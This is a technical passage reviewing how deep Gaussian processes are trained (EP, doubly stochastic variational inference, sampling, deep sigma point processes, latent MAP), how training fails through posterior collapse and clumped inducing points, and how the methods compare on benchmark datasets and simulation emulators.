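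K-means places inducing points mainly where data are dense, which can leave an isolated observation without one. Pascual Díaz removed two large stretches of a training set, leaving a few isolated points inside them. With an inducing point at each isolated point, the deep GP had a mean squared error of 0.042 in the removed stretches, compared with 0.068 for an exact GP. With badly placed inducing points, its error was 0.382. Placing inducing points by hand at important isolated observations is therefore advisable, although it takes much more computation if there are many.

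### How training fails, and how to notice

Pascual Díaz's main experiment should have favoured the deep GP. He drew ten functions of one input from a two-layer deep GP and trained a model of the same depth, with two hidden units, on up to 1,250 nearly noise-free points from each. An exact single-layer GP predicted better than the deep GP, and so did sparse single-layer GPs with 40 inducing points, even when the deep GP had 60 per function. The deep GP's scores went up and down as he added data or inducing points. Changing the optimiser, learning rate, batch size or number of steps did not fix this.

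He found four kinds of bad fit, which a user can look for in a trained model:

| Bad fit | What to check |
|---|---|
| The model explains rapid variation as output noise | Is the learned noise much larger than that of a single-layer GP? |
| Several inducing points sit almost on top of each other | How far is each inducing input from its nearest neighbour? |
| The first layer's inducing values stay very uncertain | Has their posterior variance hardly fallen, or even grown, during training? |
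| Inducing points move away from the data | Do any lie outside the range of the training inputs? |

The third kind resembles the single-value example above, where direct optimisation attributed scatter to uncertainty about u. The thesis does not test this explanation.

Another warning sign is an idle hidden unit. On the step function, the model used only one of its two hidden units, and the other became very noisy. The model still outperformed an exact GP, with a log likelihood of 0.85 against 0.32. Idle units can thus be harmless, but they leave the model with less capacity than its architecture suggests.

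Different starting values changed the results far more than different optimiser settings. Pascual Díaz compared several choices on 1,000 training points, with 50 inducing points per function:

| Model and starting values | Test log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Exact GP | 1.32 |
| Sparse GP, variational | 0.43 |
| Deep GP, greedy start | 0.79 |
| Deep GP, short length-scale in layer 1, long in layer 2 | −0.22 |
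| Deep GP, long length-scale in layer 1, short in layer 2 | −0.26 |
| Deep GP, default start | −0.38 |
| Deep GP, inducing inputs of layer 1 fixed on a grid | −0.90 |

The model that generated the data had a long length-scale in its first layer and a short one in its second, but starting training with that arrangement was no better than starting with the reverse.

The greedy start first trains an ordinary sparse GP and copies it into both units of the first layer, with a little random noise to make them differ. It then trains the second layer with the first one fixed, and finally trains everything together. This removed the bad fits and made the deep GP better than a sparse GP with the same number of inducing points, though still worse than an exact GP. The experiments used functions of a single input, so they do not show how well the greedy start works with many inputs. They do support training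 a single-layer sparse GP first, as a precaution, and treating a deep GP that scores below it as a failed run.

Having too few inducing points can also limit accuracy. On a function made of four straight pieces with jumps between them, the deep GP needed 30 inducing points for 60 training points before its log likelihood exceeded that of an exact GP. The inducing points clumped on one piece instead of spreading out. Others had already observed this with single-layer FITC, and the deep GP's extra layers did not correct it.

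### Little gain in classification

The method extends easily to two classes. With labels of +1 and −1 and a probit likelihood, the forward pass gives a Gaussian with mean m and variance v for the last function, and

$$Z = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y\, m}{\sqrt{v + 1}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution. For other likelihoods, the user can estimate Z by sampling, at the price of a small bias in $\log Z$.

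Bui and colleagues tested this on six binary datasets. The best deep GP was at most 0.03 nats better than a single-layer GP on any of them, which is about the size of the standard errors. On four datasets with three or six classes, the gain was 0.08 nats for glass identification and 0.01 to 0.03 nats for the others. By contrast, deep GPs with two or three hidden units substantially outperformed GPs in their regression experiments.

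They suspect that the results stem from the starting values and, in the multiclass case, also from the independent Gaussians in the last layer. A multiclass classifier has one output function per class, and all of these functions depend on the same hidden values, so ignoring their correlations could hurt performance. Ignoring correlations cannot explain the binary results, because a binary classifier has only one output. The multiclass datasets also had only 178 to 319 cases, which may be too few to show the benefit of a more flexible model.

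### Between expectation propagation and variational inference

Power EP generalises EP by removing only a fraction α of a data point's factor and then including the same fraction of its likelihood, that is, the likelihood raised to the power α. As in black-box α-divergence minimisation, α = 1 corresponds to EP and the limit of α = 0 to variational inference (VI). For a single-layer GP with Gaussian noise, Bui, Yan and Turner derive the result in closed form. If $D_n$ is the variance at point n that the inducing points leave unexplained, power EP treats $y_n$ as if its noise variance were $\sigma^2 + \alpha D_n$ and subtracts a penalty from the log marginal likelihood:

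$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha D_n}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For the house of 120 square metres, $D_n$ is 0.63. With a noise variance of 0.1, the three main choices give:

| α | Noise variance used for this house | Penalty, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (EP, equal to FITC) | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Towards 0 (VI) | 0.10 | 3.16 |

EP widens the error bars where the inducing points explain the data poorly, and applies no separate penalty. VI keeps the noise small and heavily penalises every poorly explained point, which pushes the inducing points towards the data. This difference helps to explain why inducing points clump together under FITC.

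Bui, Yan and Turner compared the choices for single-layer GPs on eight regression datasets, with 20 splits each and 5 to 200 inducing points. EP beat VI on log likelihood in 93% of runs and beat α = 0.5 in 71%. On squared error, α = 0.5 beat VI in 67% of runs and EP in 78%. They therefore recommend EP for log likelihood and α = 0.5 for squared error. In classification the differences were small, and α values around 0.5 did slightly better.

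These results support using EP in a deep GP only indirectly, because the deep model adds the shared factor and the Gaussian projection. Later work has relaxed both of these approximations. *Deep Gaussian Processes Using Expectation Propagation and Monte Carlo Methods* (Hernández-Muñoz, Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) combines EP with sampling. *Alpha-divergence minimization for deep Gaussian processes* (Villacampa-Calvo, Hernández-Muñoz and Hernández-Lobato, 2022) develops a training method that includes both EP and VI as special cases.

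## Training a deep Gaussian process with variational inference or sampling

Most methods for training deep GPs use variational inference (VI) rather than expectation propagation (EP). The first variational scheme, from 2013, assumed that neighbouring layers were independent, and this assumption could switch layers off during training. A 2017 method removed the assumption by sampling the hidden values and has become a standard baseline. Later methods make its Gaussian posterior more flexible or do without a posterior.

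### The 2013 scheme and its independent layers

In a deep GP, the input to the second layer is the first layer's function value plus a little noise. Damianou and Lawrence's 2013 approximation gives every hidden value its own Gaussian distribution and treats it as independent of the function value it came from. For some kernels, the lower bound on the log marginal likelihood then has a closed form. But the approximation needs a mean and a variance for every hidden value of every data point, which is about 83 million numbers for the year dataset with 90 hidden units.

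Suppose a function value has variance 1 and the noise between the layers has variance 0.01. The function value and the hidden value are then almost perfectly correlated. If VI has to treat them as independent, it gives each a variance of about 0.01 instead of about 1. The resulting loss in the bound is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + r),$$

where r is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. The loss is 2.3 nats for this pair, and it falls to zero as r does. Training can therefore raise the bound by letting noise drown out the signal, unless the layer improves the fit by more than the loss.

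Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, found that the signal-to-noise ratio of layers tended to zero when they optimised the 2013 objective. This failure is not inevitable, since Damianou and Lawrence trained models with five layers. Salimbeni and Deisenroth also point out that the approximate posterior over the outputs is only a single-layer GP with independent Gaussian inputs, so it cannot express everything the full model can.

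### Doubly stochastic variational inference, step by step

Salimbeni and Deisenroth keep the links between layers. Write $u_l$ for the inducing values of layer l and $f_l$ for its function values at the data, with the noise between layers absorbed into the kernel. Their approximate posterior is

$$q = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(f_l \mid u_l, f_{l-1})\, q(u_l), \qquad q(u_l) = \mathcal{N}(m_l, S_l).$$

The first factor is the model's own conditional distribution, so each layer still depends on the output of the layer below. Only the inducing values are Gaussian and independent between layers. For a known input, averaging over these values gives a layer a Gaussian output. With a zero prior mean, the output's mean μ and variance v follow the same formulas as in the EP method, with $m_l$ and $S_l$ in place of the cavity's mean and covariance. If $m_l$ is zero and $S_l$ equals K, the kernel matrix of the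 inducing points, the layer's approximate posterior equals its prior.

The conditional distributions appear in both the model and the approximation, so they cancel in the lower bound, leaving

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_n \mid f_{L,n})\big] - \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u_l) \,\Vert\, p(u_l)\big).$$

The expectation has no closed form with two or more layers, so the method estimates it by sampling. One training step works as follows:

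1. Draw a small batch B of data points.
2. Send each point through the hidden layers. At each layer, compute μ and v from the current input, draw ε from a standard Gaussian, and pass on $\mu + \sqrt{v}\,\varepsilon$.
3. At the last layer, compute the expected log likelihood. For Gaussian noise it is $\log \mathcal{N}(y \mid \mu, \sigma^2) - v/(2\sigma^2)$.
4. Multiply the sum over the batch by N/|B|, subtract the KL terms, and take a gradient step on the inducing points, the means and covariances, and the hyperparameters.

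The name "doubly stochastic" refers to the two sources of randomness, the batch and the ε. Neither biases the estimate of the bound or its gradient. Sampling takes little computation because the output for one data point depends only on that point's hidden values. Step 2 therefore needs one random number per unit and no covariance matrix over the whole dataset.

Sampling also avoids the Gaussian projection that EP training uses. In the earlier example of a second layer that computes $h^2$, the samples are squares of hidden draws and so are never negative. Sampling works with any kernel because it does not need kernel averages in closed form. Its predictions are the sampled mixtures of Gaussians described earlier.

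### Benchmark scores and the comparison with expectation propagation

Salimbeni and Deisenroth tested models with two to five layers on eight UCI datasets, using 20 random splits with 10% of the data held out. Every GP had 100 inducing points, and hidden layers had as many units as features, up to 30. All runs used the same settings for every dataset. They compared these models with single-layer sparse GPs with 100 and 500 inducing points, and also ran Bui and colleagues' EP code on a two-layer model of the same width. The table shows test log likelihoods.

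| Dataset | Sparse GP, 100 points | Sparse GP, 500 points | Deep GP, EP, 2 layers | Deep GP, VI, 2 layers | Deep GP, VI, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.47 | −2.40 | −2.46 | −2.47 | −2.49 |
| Concrete | −3.18 | −3.09 | −3.30 | −3.12 | −3.13 |
| Energy | −1.29 | −0.63 | −1.65 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| Kin8nm | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Naval | 6.57 | 7.01 | 4.37 | 6.76 | 6.41 |
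| Power plant | −2.79 | −2.75 | −2.78 | −2.75 | −2.73 |
| Protein | −2.91 | −2.83 | −2.81 | −2.81 | −2.71 |
| Wine | −0.95 | −0.93 | −1.51 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

With two layers, VI beat EP on six datasets, tied on protein and was 0.01 nats behind on Boston. On wine, EP could have reached a log-likelihood of −0.97 with a constant error bar, given its RMSE of 0.64, so its actual −1.51 indicates badly scaled error bars. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EP because Bui and colleagues designed their starting values for hidden layers with two units, as Salimbeni and Deisenroth acknowledge. They did not run EP with three layers because training took too long.

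The case for depth is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The deep models were about as good as the 100-point sparse GP or better, but the 500-point sparse GP had the highest log likelihood on five of the eight datasets. Salimbeni and Deisenroth argue that extra layers can be a better use of computation than extra inducing points. They report 0.87 seconds per training step for five layers and 1.71 for the 500-point GP, but they measured these times with one unit per hidden layer. Kin8nm has eight features, so its five-layer model contains 33 GPs and needs about 1.3 times as many operations as the 500-point GP. Depth is still worthwhile on this dataset, because the two-layer model needs only about a third as many operations as the 500-point GP and its log likelihood is 0.19 nats higher.

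On protein, the five-layer model's RMSE of 3.72 gives a constant-bar benchmark of −2.73, and the model scored −2.71. On power plant, the benchmark is −2.72 and the model scored −2.73. The deep GP's advantage on these datasets thus comes almost entirely from better mean predictions, even though the model can in principle vary its error bars with the input.

### A billion taxi rides

The largest dataset in the paper contains New York taxi journeys, with a billion for training and a million for testing. The task was to predict the journey time from nine features, including the time of day, the distance and the pick-up and drop-off locations. Training took 500,000 steps with batches of 10,000 journeys, or five passes over the training data.

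| Dataset | Training cases | Sparse GP, 500 points | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 463,810 | 9.89 | 9.58 | 8.98 | 8.87 |
| Airline | 700,000 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| Taxi | 1 billion | 330.7 | 281.4 | 270.4 | 266.4 |

These numbers are RMSEs. Adding layers reduced the error on all three datasets, and on the taxi data the second layer accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. On the year data, the deep Gaussian process needed five layers to reach 8.87. A network with one hidden layer trained with probabilistic backpropagation reached about the same error, 8.879, in 2015, although the two papers used different splits.

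Depth also helped on large classification problems, though it had not helped on the small ones Bui and colleagues tested. HIGGS contains 11 million simulated particle collisions, and the task is to recognise those that produce a Higgs boson. The area under the ROC curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It rose from 0.794 for the 500-point sparse GP to 0.830 with two layers and 0.846 with five. An ordinary five-layer neural network had reached 0.885.

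### What the Gaussian posterior leaves out

In this method, the distribution over hidden functions is not Gaussian, but the distribution over the inducing values is still Gaussian and independent between layers, whereas the true posterior is neither Gaussian nor independent between layers. With zero prior means, flipping the sign of a hidden unit and mirroring the next layer's function leaves the predictions unchanged, so every good fit has a mirror image. In 2018, Havasi and colleagues found evidence that the posterior is not Gaussian, including multiple peaks.

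Ignoring the dependence between layers can do harm, unlike missing a mirror-image solution. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by a, the second multiplies by b, and the data constrain the product ab to about 1 ± 0.1. Many pairs fit, such as a = 0.5 with b = 2. An approximate posterior that treats a and b as independent and centres both on 1 greatly understates the uncertainty in each layer, because it must give each a standard deviation of about 0.07 to avoid including many pairs with the wrong product.

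In the extreme case, the hidden layers lose all their uncertainty and become deterministic functions. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found in 2020 that this happens with VI with independent layers on noise-free data, according to Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues. The model then has a single warp of the input space, which gives it the same drawback as deep kernel learning.

### Sampling the inducing values

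Havasi and colleagues replace the Gaussian with samples. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the gradient of the log posterior over the whole dataset at every step. Their method, stochastic gradient HMC, estimates the gradient from a small batch and adds friction to keep the estimation noise from building up. With U for the negative log posterior of the inducing values u, r for the momentum, η for the step size and c for the friction, a simple form of the update is

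$$r \leftarrow (1-c)\,r - \eta\,\widehat{\nabla U}(u) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2c\eta), \qquad u \leftarrow u + r.$$

The distribution of the samples can have any shape and any dependence between layers. The method still has to optimise the hyperparameters, and it does so using a moving window of recent samples. Havasi and colleagues reported significantly better predictions than doubly stochastic VI, with less computation. In later tests on simulator data, described below, the ranking of methods depended on the function being learned.

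### Latent inputs and importance weighting

Another limitation is the shape of the noise. Two flats with identical records may sell for different prices because one has been renovated, so the price distribution has two peaks. In *Deep Gaussian Processes with Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, Salimbeni, Dutordoir and colleagues (2019) give each data point an extra, unobserved input w with a standard Gaussian prior. The function can then map low values of w to one peak and high values to the other.

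A Gaussian approximation to the posterior of w may be poor, so they tighten the lower bound by averaging several draws inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(y \mid x, w_k)\,p(w_k)}{q(w_k)}\right], \qquad w_k \sim q.$$

Suppose the weighted density inside the sum is 0.4 for half of the draws and 0.01 for the other half. The exact log density is log 0.205 = −1.58. The bound is −2.76 with one draw, −2.17 with two and −1.64 with ten. The gap narrows because a single good draw can make the average large, whereas every bad draw counts in full in the ordinary bound. The paper reports that the weighted bound consistently outperformed ordinary VI, especially in deeper models.

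### Approximations that link the layers

VI can also keep the Gaussian approximation but allow covariances between layers, as Lindinger, Reeb and colleagues (2020) do in *Beyond the Mean-Field*. A two-layer model with two hidden units, one output and 100 inducing points per GP has 300 inducing values. Their full covariance matrix has 45,150 distinct entries, compared with 15,150 in total for one matrix per GP, and the difference grows quickly with width. Lindinger and colleagues therefore keep only the covariances that mattered most in their experiments. They report that their method balances accuracy and calibrated uncertainty better than competing methods.

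A joint Gaussian still has only one peak. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues list later, more flexible methods that build the posterior by transforming simple random numbers with normalising flows or denoising diffusion models. These methods address both the missing peaks and the underestimated variance.

### Fitting the predictions directly

Deep sigma point processes keep the layered structure of a deep GP but do not approximate a posterior. Jankowiak and colleagues start from the observation that VI trains on one quantity and predicts with another. For a sparse GP with function variance v and noise variance σ², VI's objective contains the first expression below for each data point, while the test log likelihood uses the second:

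$$\log \mathcal{N}(y \mid \mu, \sigma^2) - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log \mathcal{N}(y \mid \mu, \sigma^2 + v).$$

For a point with an error of 3 and a noise variance of 1, both expressions equal −5.42 when the function variance v is zero. Raising v to 8 makes the total variance equal to the squared error, which improves the predictive log density to −2.52 but lowers VI's expression to −9.42. The data term in VI always increases as v shrinks, and only the KL term, which does not contain the targets, keeps v from shrinking to zero. VI therefore does not directly reward wider error bars where the model makes large errors, which may explain why the deep GPs above hardly beat error bars of constant width.

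Training directly on a deep GP's predictive density is awkward, because the density is an average over infinitely many hidden values. The log of a sampled average is biased. Jankowiak and colleagues replace the random draws with S fixed settings. In setting s, hidden unit w takes the value

$$\mu_w(x) + \xi_w^{(s)} \sigma_w(x),$$

and the prediction is a weighted mixture of the S resulting Gaussians. Training learns the offsets ξ and the mixture weights along with everything else. A standard integration grid with three points per unit would need 243 components for five hidden units, but the learned version uses ten. The objective is the sum of the log predictive densities minus a multiple of the usual KL terms, which now serve only as a regulariser.

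They compared two-layer models on 12 regression datasets with roughly 10,000 to a million points, using ten random splits and 300 inducing points per GP. The table gives the average rank among five methods, where 1 is best, but omits the fifth method, a robust variant of the deep GP.

| Method | Log likelihood | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GP, variational | 4.38 | 3.28 | 4.42 |
| Sparse GP, trained on its predictions | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.47 |
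| Deep GP, doubly stochastic VI | 3.55 | 2.98 | 3.66 |
| Deep sigma point process | 1.15 | 2.58 | 1.52 |

The deep sigma point process outperformed the variational deep GP by an average of 0.75 nats per data point. On five robotics datasets with several outputs, the difference was 0.82 nats, though the variational deep GP had a slightly better average rank on RMSE. A third layer added little for either model.

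In the second row, a single-layer GP trained on its predictive density had better log likelihoods than a two-layer deep GP trained by VI. On these datasets, the training objective affected the error bars more than the model's depth did.

These results are a strong argument against approximating a posterior when a user only needs predictions on data like the training data. They are not conclusive for other uses. The test points came from random splits, so the experiments provide little evidence about error bars far from the data. The objective for a single-layer GP also depends only on the sum σ² + v, so the data term cannot be used to separate noise from uncertainty about the function, a distinction users need when choosing the next experiment.

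### Posterior collapse

Training a variational deep GP sometimes ends in posterior collapse, where the posterior over the inducing values returns to the prior, the predicted mean is flat, and the model treats all variation in the targets as noise. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues traced this failure to the usual starting values.

Most software starts with all variational means at zero. If the hidden layers also have a zero prior mean, they map every input to values near zero. The last layer then has the same input for every training point and cannot relate the targets to the features. The noise variance that maximises the bound at this stage is

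$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[(y_n - \mu_n)^2 + v_n\big].$$

With standardised targets, a predicted mean of zero and a function variance of 1, this equals 2, twice the variance of the data. The best covariance for the inducing values is

$$S = K\Big(K + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} K_{ZX} K_{XZ}\Big)^{-1} K,$$

where $K_{ZX}$ holds the kernel values between the inducing points and the inputs to the layer. A large noise variance shrinks the second term in the bracket. So do inputs that all lie at zero, away from the inducing points. As that term vanishes, S approaches K, the prior covariance.

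An identity mean function breaks this cycle because the last layer then receives the original inputs from the start, but it does not fully protect against collapse. In one test on a step-shaped function, a ten-layer model with identity means and 20 inducing points nearly collapsed when the kernel's output variance started at 1. The same model fitted the data perfectly when the variance started at 0.1.

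A user can detect collapse from quantities that training already computes:

- The KL term of one or more layers is close to zero.
- The noise variance keeps rising, or is close to the variance of the targets.
- The predicted mean hardly changes with the input.

More layers, fewer inducing points and larger starting covariances all made collapse more likely. With zero means and small starting covariances of $10^{-5}$ in every layer, models with five inducing points collapsed at three and five layers, while none with 100 inducing points did. When the output layer's covariance started at the prior instead, four of the nine combinations of depth and inducing points collapsed, including a five-layer model with 100 inducing points.

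Whitening the inducing values makes training steadier, although the model can still collapse. A whitened model has inducing values $u = Lv$, plus the prior mean, where $LL^\top = K$, and training learns a distribution over $v$, whose prior is a standard Gaussian. Without whitening, the KL term contains $\tfrac{1}{2} m^\top K^{-1} m$. For two inducing points with a correlation of 0.99, $K$ has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, so this term curves 199 times more sharply in one direction than in the other, and no single step size suits both. Whitening makes the curvature equal in all directions and removes the kernel and the inducing locations from the KL term.

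Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues recommend whitening, a small starting noise variance, small starting covariances and plenty of inducing points. If a model still collapses, they suggest lowering the kernel's output variance. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues also found that Salimbeni and Deisenroth's paper gives a starting noise variance of 0.01 but the released code uses 1, so the software's settings are worth checking.

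Their starting values for zero-mean models make the hidden layers imitate the identity. If the inducing points lie on training inputs, these values can also put the last layer close to the targets. On the step function, starting the last layer near the targets cut the initial RMSE from 1.00 to 0.16, but it raised the initial KL term of the whitened model from about 2,600 to 773,000. With a length-scale of 2 instead of 0.1, the KL term was 8.8 million, so this start requires a length-scale suited to the data.

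### Emulating costly simulations

Engineers and scientists often replace a slow computer simulation with a statistical model, called an emulator or surrogate, trained on a limited number of runs. Deep GPs suit this task when the output changes smoothly in some regions and abruptly in others. The outputs usually have little or no noise, and users care about the error bars because they use them to choose which simulation to run next.

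A fully Bayesian approach samples the hidden values at all training inputs, together with the kernel hyperparameters, by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Each step requires factorising N × N matrices. Sauer, Cooper and Gramacy (2023), in *Vecchia-approximated Deep Gaussian Processes for Computer Experiments*, reduce this cost with the Vecchia approximation, which conditions each value on a few neighbours instead of on all earlier values:

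$$p(y) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} p\big(y_i \mid y_{c(i)}\big),$$

where c(i) is a small set of earlier points. With 10,000 runs and 25 neighbours, the work per factorisation falls by a factor of about 6,400. They applied the method to simulation campaigns of up to about 100,000 runs and reported better predictions and uncertainty estimates than faster, optimisation-based deep GPs.

Stochastic imputation is a compromise between sampling and optimisation. In *Deep Gaussian Process Emulation Using Stochastic Imputation*, Ming, Williamson and Guillas (2023) draw plausible hidden values, fit each GP to them as if they were observed, and repeat. Once the hidden values are filled in, every layer is an ordinary GP, and the mean and variance of the final prediction have closed forms. Ming et al. report efficiency comparable to that of doubly stochastic VI and uncertainty estimates comparable to those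 of the fully Bayesian approach.

Chang and Sung (2026), in *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation*, go further and use only one set of hidden values, the most probable one. MAP stands for maximum a posteriori. Their method maximises

$$\log p(W \mid X) + \log p(y \mid W)$$

over the matrix W of hidden values and the hyperparameters. The first term keeps the hidden values a smooth function of the inputs, and the second rewards hidden values that explain the outputs. Predictions account for uncertainty in the hidden values of a new input, but not of the training inputs.

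Small batches bias the gradient here because a GP's likelihood does not split into a sum over data points, and a batch leaves out its points' correlations with the rest of the data. Chang and Sung therefore increase the batch size with the square root of the number of passes, from 150 to about 475 over 1,000 passes. For more than 1,000 training runs, they also use simplified predictions that leave out the first layer's uncertainty.

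They compared their method with Vecchia MCMC, stochastic gradient HMC and two implementations of doubly stochastic VI, on ten test functions and three sets of real simulations. The largest set was of atmospheric drag on the GRACE satellite, with seven inputs, 10,000 training runs and 50,000 test runs for each of three gases. All methods ran on eight processor cores.

| Method | Time per run, GRACE | Accuracy on GRACE | Results on the test functions |
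|---|---|---|---|
| Latent MAP | 30–40 minutes | Lowest median percentage error for all three gases | Near the best on most, weak on one |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 30–40 minutes | CRPS among the two best | Strong on several, poor on two with abrupt changes |
| Doubly stochastic VI, GPflux | 30–40 minutes | Generally less competitive | Variable |
| Doubly stochastic VI, GPyTorch | A few minutes | Generally less competitive | Best on some with many runs |
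| Vecchia MCMC | Over 200 minutes | Generally less competitive | Excellent on the function with the sharpest local variation |

The smaller simulations gave mixed results. On 500 simulations of an explosive, latent MAP had the best median CRPS and about the same RMSE as VI. On 5,000 simulations of a high-pressure physics experiment, stochastic gradient HMC had the best CRPS, and it and the GPyTorch version of VI had slightly lower RMSEs than latent MAP.

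The settings limit what these comparisons can establish about the methods. Chang and Sung ran Vecchia MCMC for 2,000 iterations, fewer than the software's default, and note that longer runs might improve it. The two versions of VI differed in kernels, starting values and, above all, batch sizes. With 10,000 training points, 1,000 passes through the data amount to 1,000 gradient steps in the GPyTorch version and 313,000 in the GPflux version. Salimbeni and Deisenroth used 20,000 steps even for small datasets, so the fastest method in the table may have stopped too early.

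### The methods side by side

M is the number of inducing points per GP, and N is the number of data points. The EP row refers to the method from the previous section.

| Method | Approximation | Cost | Typical failure | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP with a shared factor | Gaussian inducing values; a Gaussian passed between layers | Order $NM^2$ per GP and pass | Bad local optima, clumped inducing points | geepee (Python) |
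| Doubly stochastic VI | Gaussian inducing values, independent between layers | Order $NM^2$ per GP and pass | Posterior collapse, nearly constant error bars | GPflux, GPyTorch (Python) |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | Samples of the inducing values | Similar to the GPflux version of VI on GRACE | Poor fits to some functions with abrupt changes | Authors' code (Python) |
| Importance-weighted VI | K weighted draws per data point | Grows with K | Little gain if few draws fit the target | Authors' code (Python) |
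| VI with linked layers | One Gaussian with covariances across layers | Larger covariance matrices than standard VI | Misses additional peaks | Authors' code (Python) |
| Deep sigma point process | No posterior; a mixture fitted to the targets | S mixture components per data point | Does not separate noise from ignorance of the function | GPyTorch (Python) |
| Vecchia MCMC | Each value depends on a few neighbours | Over 200 minutes for 10,000 runs | Chains stopped too early | deepgp (R) |
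| Stochastic imputation | Sampled hidden values, optimised hyperparameters | Repeated fits of ordinary GPs | Too few imputations understate uncertainty | dgpsi (Python) |
| Latent MAP | One set of hidden values | 30–40 minutes for 10,000 runs | Omits uncertainty about the training inputs' hidden values | LaMPDGP (R) |

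## The 2016 comparison of deep Gaussian processes with Bayesian neural networks

In 2016, Bui and colleagues published the largest comparison of deep GPs and Bayesian neural networks up to that time. They concluded that deep GPs always outperform single-layer GPs and are "almost always better" than Bayesian networks. Deep GPs come first in their ranking by log likelihood, but several of the prediction errors they reported are far lower than any others found on the same data, before or since, and nobody has published an explanation.

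### Sixteen configurations on ten datasets

The comparison used the ten UCI datasets from the 2015 PBP experiments, with the same 166 training and test splits. Bui and colleagues produced 13 of the 16 sets of results and took the other three from earlier papers.

| Method | Configurations | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Graves's variational method | 1 hidden layer | Copied from the 2015 PBP paper |
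| PBP | 1 hidden layer | Copied from the 2015 PBP paper |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 hidden layer | Copied from Gal and Ghahramani |
| Variational inference with reparameterisation | 1 and 2 hidden layers | New runs |
| SGLD | 1 and 2 hidden layers | New runs |
| HMC | 1 hidden layer | New runs |
| Sparse GP | 50 and 100 inducing points | New runs |
| Deep GP, two GP layers | 1, 2 or 3 hidden units, each with 50 and 100 inducing points | New runs |

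Reparameterisation means writing each sampled weight as its mean plus its standard deviation times a random number, so that gradients can be computed for the mean and standard deviation. The networks had the same layer widths as in the 2015 experiments. The GPs and deep GPs had twice as many inducing points on protein and year as on the other datasets, so the two settings for the number of inducing points are called "small" and "large" below. Bui and colleagues chose these settings so that the deep GPs would take no longer to run than the other methods.

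The amount of tuning differed between methods. The deep GPs used the optimiser's default learning rate. For SGLD, Bui and colleagues tuned two step sizes by hand on each dataset, one for the weights and one for the noise level. For HMC, they ran an automatic search, which took about three days on the protein dataset. The year dataset was too large for HMC.

To summarise the results, they ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks. They then applied a test described by Demšar in 2006, under which two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than a critical distance. In the usual form of this test, the critical distance at the 5% level for k methods and n independent trials is

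$$q_k \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}},$$

where $q_k$ is 3.39 for the 15 methods in the main ranking, which omits Graves's method. Counting the ten datasets as trials gives a distance of 6.8 ranks. Counting all 166 splits gives 1.7, but the splits of one dataset share most of their data and are not independent. With the stricter distance, the best deep GP is significantly better than PBP, dropout and SGLD, but not better than HMC, the two-layer variational network or a single-layer GP.

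### Accuracy and uncertainty give different rankings

The table shows the average ranks among all 16 configurations, where 1 is best.

| Method | Log likelihood | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Deep GP, 3 units, large | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Deep GP, 2 units, large | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Sparse GP, large | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Variational, 2 layers | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| HMC | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| SGLD, 2 layers | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Dropout | 12.1 | 12.0 |
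| SGLD, 1 layer | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| PBP | 13.7 | 12.5 |

Two-layer SGLD nearly matches the best deep GP on RMSE, but on log likelihood it is seven ranks behind, and one-layer SGLD is ten behind. PBP ranks low on both measures. HMC's published average rank of 8.8 understates its performance, because that figure can be reproduced only by ranking HMC last on the year dataset, where it was never run. Its average rank over the other nine datasets is 8.0.

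In his Cambridge thesis, *Efficient Deterministic Approximate Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Process models*, Bui (2017) finds it unsurprising that SGLD's means are accurate, because the algorithm resembles ordinary stochastic gradient training. Its low log likelihoods must then come from its error bars. With the same means and constant error bars of the best width, the log likelihood would be −1.419 − ln(RMSE). On the power plant dataset, two-layer SGLD has an RMSE of 1.25, which gives a benchmark of about −1.64, compared with the reported −2.61.

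| Dataset | SGLD's RMSE (2 layers) | Benchmark | Reported log likelihood | Difference, SGLD | Difference, deep GP (3 units, large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.96 | −2.09 | −2.38 | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Concrete | 3.70 | −2.73 | −3.01 | −0.28 | +0.42 |
| Energy | 0.91 | −1.32 | −2.21 | −0.89 | −0.07 |
| Power plant | 1.25 | −1.64 | −2.61 | −0.97 | +0.21 |
| Yacht | 2.48 | −2.33 | −3.23 | −0.90 | +0.52 |

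The deep GP beats its own benchmark on four of the five datasets, as one would expect if it gave wider error bars to harder cases. SGLD falls short on all five, and PBP never beat the benchmark in 2015.

The power plant scores also suggest that SGLD's error bars were much too wide for the two-layer network. Adding the second hidden layer nearly halved SGLD's RMSE, from 2.42 to 1.25, but raised its log likelihood only from −2.67 to −2.61. A constant error bar with a standard deviation of 5.2, more than four times the two-layer network's RMSE, would reproduce both log likelihoods to within about 0.01 nats. The scores don't prove this, because error bars about half the right width would lower the two-layer network's log likelihood just as much.

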